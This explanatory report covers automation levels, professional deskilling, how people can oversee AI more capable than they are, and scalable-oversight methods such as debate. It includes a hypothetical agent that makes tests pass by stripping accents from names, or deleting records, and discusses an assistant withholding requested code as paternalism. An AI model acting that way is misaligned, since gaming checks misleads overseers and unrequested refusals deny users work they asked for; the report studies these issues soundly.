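But answering first did not help people learn in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment. After the student answers, the assistant might do better to show her the blood test and the rule for adjusting the dose, then let her correct her answer before it reveals its recommendation.

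The same requirement would slow the specialist down with every routine patient. It might suit her in unusual or dangerous cases, while a student could have it throughout training. Neither should have to wait for advice in an emergency. Users may also resist the requirement, since people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment tended to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted more. If both the specialist and the student can switch it off, the people who need it most may be the first to do so.

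### Testing the choice itself

None of these experiments compared people who set the depth of explanation with people who received the same depth without choosing it. Schworm and Renkl's student teachers could choose whether to open an explanation but not how long it was, and the comparison group had no explanations. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length themselves. There is therefore little direct evidence on letting users set the depth, and advice about it rests mostly on experiments about related choices.

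A yoked design would be easier to use here than with a full conversation. Researchers could write three versions of each explanation in advance. Ana would choose a version for each recommendation, and Ben would get the same one. Other groups would see only the short version or only the long one. The researchers would need to measure how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. They would also need to test everyone later without help, because the best setting for making decisions may not be the best one for learning.

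The assistant's error rate would matter too. In the experiments on judging advice, the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, so people had good reason to check it. Current models make far fewer mistakes on many routine questions. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 cases, checking it is worth much less on average, and users may sensibly choose the shortest explanation. A test with frequent errors would make users look more careful than they are in ordinary work, but a test with a realistic error rate would need many more cases to show what happens when the assistant is wrong.

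## Who sets the level of automation at work, and what happens to professional skill

Most professionals already have the skills their work needs, so the main risk of relying on automation is deskilling, or losing those skills. Engineers automated parts of flying and plant control long before chatbots, and researchers have studied how much of a job to hand to a machine, who should decide, and what people can still do on their own afterwards.

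### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automatic systems by how much they decide. At a low level, the system offers a person several options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless she stops it. At the highest level, it acts without her. Later researchers divided tasks into four stages, because a machine can do all of one stage and leave the next to a person. The table applies these stages to a hospital patient with poor kidney function.

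| Stage | What the software might do | What the doctor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Flag an abnormal blood test | Interpret it, then choose and give the dose |
| Analysing it | Conclude that the kidneys are working poorly | Choose and give the dose |
| Choosing an action | Recommend half the usual dose | Approve and give the dose |
| Carrying it out | Set a pump to deliver the dose | Watch the pump |

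Researchers speak of a higher degree of automation when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

Automation is adaptable if the operator sets its level and adaptive if the system does. A pilot who switches the autopilot on and off is using adaptable automation. In a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins write that adaptive automation changes in real time in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a system can also respond to critical events, the operator's physiology or a model of the operator's thinking. The distinction is similar to that between help the user requests and help the system schedules.

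### The case for each

The main argument for adaptive automation is that an overloaded operator may be too busy to notice that she needs help, and choosing a level of automation adds to her work. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

By contrast, Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, favors letting the operator set the level of automation. An operator may know about a problem that no sensor detects, and if she changes the level herself, she knows what the machine is now doing. When the system changes it, she may have to take over work unexpectedly. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, warns that badly managed handovers of this kind can be catastrophic. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) points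 out that differences in motivation and preferences affect how well people work with a machine, and that a higher level of automation doesn't always reduce their workload.

To compare the two approaches, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues trained 36 people for three hours to run a simulated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, partly under noise. One group set the level of automation themselves. The system set it for the other two groups, in response to events in one and to the person's performance in the other.

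No group performed clearly better, but each had only about 12 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who set the level themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose own performance triggered changes in level reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

*Teaming with Technology* finds similar problems with changes triggered by performance. Badly timed or hard-to-understand changes can reduce trust and make it harder for people to keep their skills. People trusted adaptive systems more appropriately when events or the operator's condition triggered the changes, and when the operator could see each change and quickly override it. Such a system gives the operator much of the control that adaptable automation offers.

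In another experiment, Sauer and colleagues varied how 60 people chose the level of automation. Some could change it freely, some received prompts, and others had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose high levels. This is a sensible response to stress, but it means people who control the level may get the least manual practice in difficult conditions.

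Choosing how much a system explains doesn't seem to improve people's judgment either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators used automation more accurately when they could see more about how it worked. But they were no more accurate when they chose the amount of information than when the researchers set it.

### Better routine work, worse failures

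The degree of automation may matter more than who sets it. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation to measure how results varied with the degree of automation. The correlation is 1 if results always rise with more automation and −1 if they always fall.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
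|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but left people less able to take over when the automation failed. The workload result is the least consistent, since more automation raised reported workload in two of the experiments.

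The trade-off was sharper in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. There, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure seems to come from only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is happening, and recommend leaving people some part in decisions if they may have to take over.

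Whether the trade-off is worth accepting depends on how often the automation fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose doctors use software that only analyses test results. They make mistakes with 3% of patients when it works and 20% when it fails. With software that also picks the dose, the figures are 1% and 50%. If *f* is the share of cases in which the software fails, then:

overall error rate = (1 − f) × error rate when it works + f × error rate when it fails

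The two programs are equally safe when *f* is about 6%. If the software fails less often than that, doctors make fewer mistakes when it picks the dose. But if a mistake made during a failure does ten times as much harm as any other, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. So very reliable automation can be the better choice even though people cope worse when it fails.

Most participants in these experiments were students, and Onnasch and colleagues ranked results by statistical significance rather than by the size of the difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where systems behave in unexpected ways. Performance also depends on which part of a task is automated. In Taylor's *What to Automate* (2013), people controlling a ground vehicle had either audible alerts or help with driving. The task was visually demanding, and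 those with alerts performed better but felt more time pressure.

These results concern awareness more than lasting skill. An operator who has just handed a task to a machine may cope badly with a failure because she has lost track of what is happening, even if she still knows how to do the work.

### Ten minutes of manual work

A short return to manual work can make people more alert. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people did two tasks in a flight simulator while an automatic system checked the engines. They also had to notice when this system failed, but they rarely did in the first 40 minutes.

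Some participants then checked the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures. In one group, everyone did the manual work, while in another only people who had been monitoring poorly did it. Both arrangements helped, so a system may not need to give manual work to people who are already attentive.

The researchers decided when the manual work happened, so the experiment doesn't show that operators would choose it at the right time. Someone whose attention has slipped may not notice that it has. The experiment also lasted only 90 minutes, so it can't show whether occasional manual work preserves skill over years.

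### What pilots keep and lose

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised.

Pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

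Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. But their results suggest that the usual idea of manual practice may be too narrow, because a pilot who steers by hand while a computer plans the route is practising the skill that seems to last best.

Pilots can also get worse at flying by hand without practice. In a 2016 simulator study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more precisely by hand than long-haul pilots.

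### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and professional skill comes from four Polish clinics that examine patients for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on some days and off others, and the doctors did not choose which. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

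The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' sex and whether they were over 60 made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed.

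The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or had less time. Osmani also questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

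The results from days with AI give this criticism some support. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% before the clinics had AI. If the AI was helping, something else must have lowered their results, such as a heavier workload or different patients. But doctors might also have searched less carefully on all days because they had come to rely on the AI.

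The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. Clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to move back towards the average.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they were practicing regularly. It seems more likely that they changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for growths. Doctors might be able to reverse such a habit much faster than they could relearn a skill.

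### Studies that found no lasting decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
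|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the removal were reliably different from those before AI. The less experienced doctors' average stayed somewhat above its starting level, but almost all of that difference disappears after accounting for which doctors did the examinations. The three who had found growths least often at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two, so a moderate loss is still possible.

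Pedersen and colleagues offer one way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any harmful effect may fade after doctors stop. If so, doctors who alternate between working with and without AI could be at more risk than those who give it up completely.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who alternated between working with and without AI over three years at a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had it. In rooms without AI, doctors who had found many adenomas before it arrived continued to improve, while those who had found fewer showed no reliable change. This is evidence against a steady decline in skill, but as Pedersen and colleagues point out, ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss. An editorial,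 *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling from clinical AI only in the Polish study. Together, the three colonoscopy studies give little reason to expect a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, but more reason to worry about lapses in attention while doctors use AI regularly.

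Trainees face a different risk. An editorial described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (the limbic) warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is removed. Shen and Tamkin's experiment raises a similar concern about programmers, but it tested how well they learned an unfamiliar library, not whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

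### Rules that require practice

Aviation regulators have tried to preserve pilots' manual flying skills through advice and compulsory training. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to an increase in handling errors by encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. FAA rules also require airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including a departure and an arrival on instruments.

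It is hard to tell whether the 2013 advice worked. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not established whether pilots had enough training and experience to keep the skill. A proper test would compare pilots who did different amounts of manual practice and include the navigation and fault-finding tasks that the pilots in Casner's study found difficult.

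Some doctors want a similar approach in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI turned off. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. They don't think practising a skill less is always harmful. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors can focus more on examining the entire bowel wall, as long as they can still manage when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

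However, the Polish clinics already had days without AI, and the lower detection rate was measured on those days. Turning the AI off may therefore not be enough. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed, which ordinary examinations rarely provide. Keeping separate records of results with and without AI seems more useful, because a hospital that recorded only overall results might not notice that its doctors were doing worse without AI.

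### What professionals choose for themselves

These studies provide little evidence about what level of automation experienced professionals choose in everyday work. In the Polish clinics, whether the AI was on depended on the date. In Norway, it depended on the phase of the study, and in the pilot experiment the researchers set the level. Sauer's volunteers could choose, but they had only a few hours of training.

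Experienced people may not practise enough unprompted. Many of Casner's pilots said they rarely practised flying by hand, although airline policies and busy airspace also limit when they can. But professionals don't always want as much automation as possible. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the AI's sound alerts disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the AI effectively.

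Professionals also have a good reason to put off practicing without automation: passengers or patients may be harmed. In the months after the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 when it was on than when it was off. If the AI caused that difference, every 100 examinations done without it for practice would leave about three more patients with undetected adenomas, so a doctor thinking only about her current patient would always leave it on.

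Simulators avoid this conflict, since nobody gets hurt if a pilot or doctor makes a mistake in one. An employer could let professionals set the level of automation during ordinary work but require regular practice in a simulator, including a test of whether each person can still do the job without automation.

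## Whether retained skill lets people oversee AI more capable than they are

People who want to protect professional skills often give oversight as the reason, because someone has to notice when an AI system is wrong. The argument has five steps:

1. People have to catch the errors that AI systems make.
2. Catching an error takes skill in the work.
3. People keep that skill only if they practise it.
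4. Unlimited AI help takes the practice away.
5. AI assistance should therefore leave people enough practice.

Shen and Tamkin make this argument about software, where engineers can test and repair AI-written code before its release only if they understand code.

Human checking matters most when an AI's error could do serious damage and no test would reveal it. It matters less when a program crashes, because an automatic test can find that, or when a chatbot suggests a bad name for a cat, because the mistake hardly matters.

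Catching errors takes skill, but skill isn't enough. When the AI was wrong in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people with immediate access to its suggestion did far worse than people working alone. Both groups were presumably equally able to do the task, but most people who saw the suggestion didn't use that ability.

The need for practice also varies. The studies of pilots and endoscopists suggest that experienced people keep some skills for a long time with little practice. The risk of too little practice is clearer for people who are still learning.

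Unlimited help removes practice mainly for people who hand over the work, and most AI users in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment didn't hand it over. Heavy use of AI also gives people practice in reviewing. If reviewing is what prepares people to find errors, an employer who makes programmers write code by hand every Friday may be protecting the wrong skill.

### The parts of oversight competence

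Oversight competence is the ability to tell whether an AI system's work is wrong, and to correct or stop it. It has at least four parts. Suppose the junior programmer whose program crashes on names with accents now has an AI agent that repairs and tests the code without her. The agent stops the crash by removing the accents from every name.

| Part | What the programmer has to do | Practice that probably trains it |
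|---|---|---|
| Stating what she wants | Ask for names to stay exactly as customers write them | Talking to customers, and seeing what agents do with vague requests |
| Noticing something wrong | Spot that "José" has become "Jose" | Reviewing AI work and finding out what she missed |
| Diagnosing it | Find the line that removes the accents | Writing and debugging code without help |
| Deciding to stop or override | Hold back the release although every test passes | Rehearsing such decisions, with the authority to make them |

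The last column is mostly inference, but Shen and Tamkin's analysis of programming supports part of it. They argue that overseeing AI-written code takes debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, while remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less. Their quiz tested those three skills and had no code-writing questions, so the programmers who had used AI scored lower on skills that oversight needs. But the quiz didn't ask anyone to review a complete piece of AI work, so it can't show how many more errors those who hadn't used AI would have caught.

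People may still have to write code to learn how to read it, since the programmers who worked without AI probably learned debugging by fixing their own mistakes.

Reviewing can also be poor practice. In the hint-writing experiment, students explaining the faults in other people's programs seemed to learn less if they saw an AI's hint first. This suggests that people learn most from reviewing when they look for the error before an AI points it out.

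Deciding to stop depends least on technical skill. A programmer may know exactly what is wrong and release the code anyway because her manager wants it today.

### A better system with a weaker reviewer

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on the system and the reviewer together:

errors left = outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The table shows some hypothetical results for 1,000 outputs.

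| | Error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, practised reviewer | 10% | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Better system, weaker reviewer | 4% | 40 | 20% | 32 |
| Better system, practised reviewer | 4% | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| Much better system, no reviewer | 1% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

If an AI system makes 100 errors and its reviewer catches 70% of them, 30 remain. A better system that makes only 40 errors would still leave 32 if the reviewer had lost so much skill that she caught only 20%. She would have to catch 25% to match the earlier result. If she had kept her skill and still caught 70%, only 12 errors would remain.

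The last row shows a limit to the argument. Once a system's error rate falls below 3%, its unreviewed output contains fewer errors than the older system's output did after a good reviewer checked it, and is safer if those errors are no more harmful. Whether losing skill makes people less safe therefore depends partly on how fast the systems improve.

A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors for reasons other than lost skill. When errors are rare, her attention may drift, as it did for the people in the flight simulator who rarely noticed that the engine monitoring had failed. The errors a better system still makes may also be harder to spot. More practice doing the work would help with lost skill, and perhaps with subtle errors, but it would do less to keep her attention from drifting.

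The weaker reviewer also gets less chance to improve, because she finds only eight errors in 1,000 outputs, compared with 70 for the practised reviewer of the older system. An employer could add known errors to her work, much as airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This would give her practice and feedback, and show the employer roughly what share of errors she catches. Ordinary work doesn't reveal that share because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed.

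### When the system is better than its reviewer

In the cases so far, the reviewer could recognise an error when she looked for one. That may no longer be true of much technical work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models and skilled people the same tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models usually match or beat these people on coding and optimisation tasks. If a specialist is less accurate than the system she oversees, she will usually be wrong when they disagree, and maintaining her current skill won't change that.

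Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 98% right. A specialist working alone would get 90% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They would disagree on 116 questions, and the system would be wrong on only 18 of those. If she overruled it whenever they disagreed, there would be 100 wrong answers instead of 20.

But she could investigate each disagreement. If she can establish who is right, she will catch 18 of the system's 20 errors. If her accuracy had fallen to 70%, she would have to investigate 308 disagreements and would catch 14 errors. So her skill can still be useful after the system becomes more accurate than she is, provided she has some way to settle a disagreement.

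This example assumes favorable conditions for the specialist. She has to answer every question herself before seeing the system's answer, which gives up most of the time the AI could save. She and the system will also probably get some of the same difficult cases wrong, as in the antibiotic example.

Models don't have the same advantage on every task. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. But models are improving at designing tests, and METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

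OpenAI's internal results are just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A person may therefore be unable to match an AI on one part of a project but still be the better judge of another part.

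### Checking an answer instead of producing it

A reviewer can sometimes check work she couldn't do herself. The student who needed a line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 can check the answer 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 without knowing how to derive it. She substitutes the point's coordinates, finds that −4 − 9 + 13 = 0, and sees that the x and y terms match those of the original line. A programmer can also run a program she couldn't have written and see whether it gives the right results.

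Even an easy check can fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. In its analysis, the reliability of checking depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly.

Suppose a properly done check passes a false claim 20% of the time, and a badly done check always passes it. If a reviewer does 10% of her checks badly, a false claim passes any one check 28% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) and passes three unrelated checks about 2% of the time. If she does 40% of them badly, those figures rise to 52% and about 14%.

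Checking therefore changes which skills people need but doesn't remove the need for skill. Repeating a check also helps less than this calculation suggests if the reviewer misunderstands something, because she may make the same mistake each time.

Some work is as hard to check as it is to do. A test shows whether a program handles the cases someone thought of, but finding a security flaw nobody expected may take as much expertise as writing secure code.

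The error may also be in the goal rather than the technique. The agent that removed accents did what its tests required, and its code may have been flawless. Someone who can't program could still object that the code misspells customers' names. People can catch this kind of error even in the work of a system far more skilled than they are, because they know what they want.

But an error in the goal is easy for a non-specialist to catch only when its consequences are visible. If the agent had stopped the crash by deleting the records of customers with accents in their names, the remaining list would look correct, and the programmer would need to count the records or read the code to discover the problem.

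### Debates, critiques and smaller pieces

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise stronger ones. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes several. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In task decomposition, people supervise the parts of a problem that is too hard to check as a whole. A critique points out faults in an answer, and a further critique can examine the first one. A person reading critiques can reject them all, unlike a debate judge, who has to pick a side.

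*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the AI sometimes invented problems. A reviewer who can't tell a real flaw from an invented one may change work that was already right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people recruited online. Each participant chose between one true and one false statement. The statements covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). In the debate experiments, participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. They then chose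 again.

Another group questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. The table shows the share of correct choices. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Arrangement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
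| Debate, with votes combined and weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3%* |

Debate helped people in this experiment, but hearing from a single adviser did not, and a single adviser is usually all someone has when deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. A real assistant is right more often than the adviser in this experiment, so people can gain from following it, but they may be no better at spotting its mistakes.

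The 16-point gain overstates how much debate helped. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief about the subject, and the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. Their final accuracy was less than eight points above 50%.

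People had some idea of when they were right. After a debate, 61.3% of individual judgments were correct, but 75.0% were correct when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A reviewer who decided only those high-confidence cases would be more reliable but would have to pass almost three quarters of the cases to someone else.

Combining people's votes gave the best results. Letting groups discuss the debate did not help, as group members were right about 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% afterwards. An organisation that uses several reviewers may therefore do better to collect their judgments separately.

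Some AI judges did much better than people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. The comparison is unfair to the participants, because the models did not have to start with false beliefs half the time. Even so, a weaker AI might be a better judge of such questions than a non-specialist who has read a debate. Carro and colleagues see their results as support for human oversight through debate, but people who are right 58% or even 65% of the time would be poor overseers of anything dangerous.

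Palod and colleagues' experiment also found a modest benefit from arguments on both sides among people who could not solve the problem themselves.

It is unclear whether people learn from these aids or come to depend on them. The closest test of learning comes from the group that answered a different question after the debate. Their result of 58.4% could be due to chance, since the plausible range is 49% to 67%. Even a clear gain would show only that people had learned something about supersonic aircraft, not that they had become better at judging an AI's arguments. To test that, Carro and colleagues would have needed to give people new claims later without a debate.

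These aids may also work less well when people need them most. In 2025, Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Engineers who review more than they write

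AI developers' staff were among the first people to supervise AI doing large amounts of the work they used to do themselves. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about using its model Claude. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. One estimated that over 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

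Many engineers gave Claude tasks whose results they could easily check. But some also used it for work outside their expertise, as when backend engineers built interfaces. They could produce more this way, but were probably less able to spot a bad solution. Someone without experience might have accepted a proposal from Claude that a security engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer.

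Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. One employee worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Another said skills might weaken because Claude goes straight to the problem, whereas engineers who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that doesn't contain the answer.

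A senior engineer mostly used AI when they already knew the right answer, and credited this knowledge to years of working without AI. They thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Some staff occasionally solve a problem themselves to maintain their skills, even when they know Claude could do it.

Others were unconcerned. One accepted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. Another objected that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will someday return to the way it was. That is a good reply to someone who wants to preserve the ability to write code for its own sake, but not to the colleague who worried about safety, because an engineer who never writes code again may still have to judge code.

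The accounts are better evidence of what engineers worry about than of how well they supervise. Anthropic didn't measure how many of Claude's errors the engineers caught, and the engineers gave their views under their own names to an employer that sells Claude. The models they used in August 2025 are also old now.

Engineers stepped in less often over time, according to logs of their work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of about 10 to 21, and the number of messages a person sent it per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This gave engineers fewer natural moments to notice that something was going wrong.

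Agents have since taken over longer pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These decisions depend mainly on knowing what one wants and when to stop. But a researcher who no longer runs experiments may find it harder to notice that a promising result came from a faulty experiment.

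### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system and its risks, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
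- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act usually requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

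None of these requirements had taken effect for high-risk systems by late 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and marking exams. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments delayed the rules but changed little of substance.

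The hospital assistant that recommends drug doses would probably count as a medical device, so Article 14 may not protect its overseers until August 2028. An ordinary coding assistant is not usually a high-risk system, so the article would not protect the junior programmer.

Article 14 covers noticing errors, interpreting them and stopping the system, and Article 26 adds that overseers need competence and authority. The requirement to stay aware of overreliance may achieve less. Many of the chess players knew they were asking for too much help but kept asking.

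Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires them to practise without AI. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can oversee the dosing assistant would have to test them, for example by mixing in simulated patients for whom it knows the assistant's dose is wrong.

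## When a system may limit the user's choice

Some kinds of AI help leave people less able to work alone, and some users keep asking for such help even though they know this. Whether a system may refuse them also depends on whose aims the refusal would serve, because a person can have good reasons to give up a skill or never learn it.

Paternalism means limiting someone's freedom against her will for her own good. Soft paternalism protects people from choices they would not endorse, while hard paternalism overrides choices they do endorse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished the two by how voluntary the choice is. Ignorance, pressure and impulse all make a choice less voluntary. John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. Stopping him is soft paternalism if he doesn't know about the danger, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it,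 but it is hard paternalism if he knows and wants to cross anyway.

Suppose the junior programmer and the owner of a small shop each ask an AI assistant to fix a program that crashes on names with accents. The programmer has told the assistant that she wants to learn to find such faults herself. The shop owner wants her customer list back before she opens at nine.

If the assistant withholds the code from the shop owner and instead asks her a question about how computers store text, that is hard paternalism, because she knows she will learn nothing from a finished repair and doesn't mind. Withholding it from the programmer may be soft paternalism, because the code could defeat her stated aim. But if her manager needs the repair within the hour, the programmer may want the code now and hints tomorrow. An assistant therefore needs to know what she would endorse for this request, and it can't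 infer that from her general wish to learn.

It is harder to say whether a choice made under temptation is voluntary. A chess player who presses a button to see the best move knows what it does and isn't forced to press it, yet she may regret it afterwards. Feinberg's test recognizes that impulse can make a choice less voluntary, but if every tempting choice counted as involuntary, soft paternalism would permit almost any limit. What she said she wanted before she was tempted is better evidence for whether to limit her choice than an observer's guess about what she ought to want.

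### Who should decide

The case for letting users decide is that an adult usually knows better than a software company what her time is worth. If the shop owner would need 20 hours to learn to repair faults that take up two hours of her time each year, she would need at least ten years to get the time back. In an experiment that tests people without AI, every skill they fail to learn counts as a loss, but most people are content not to know how to repair their own software. Giving up one skill can also free up time to learn another. The programmer might let an assistant write routine database code and spend the afternoon learning about security.

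Users do misjudge what they know and which kinds of help teach them. That is a good reason to give them better information, but it doesn't show that someone else would choose better for them.

The case for letting the system decide is that users' choices can work against their own aims. The chess players had signed up to improve, but those who could ask for the best move learned less. In the INSEAD Knowledge article, Poulidis argues that awareness isn't enough to protect people and that educational software should decide when to help. He would restrict help only on problems that are hard but within the learner's reach.

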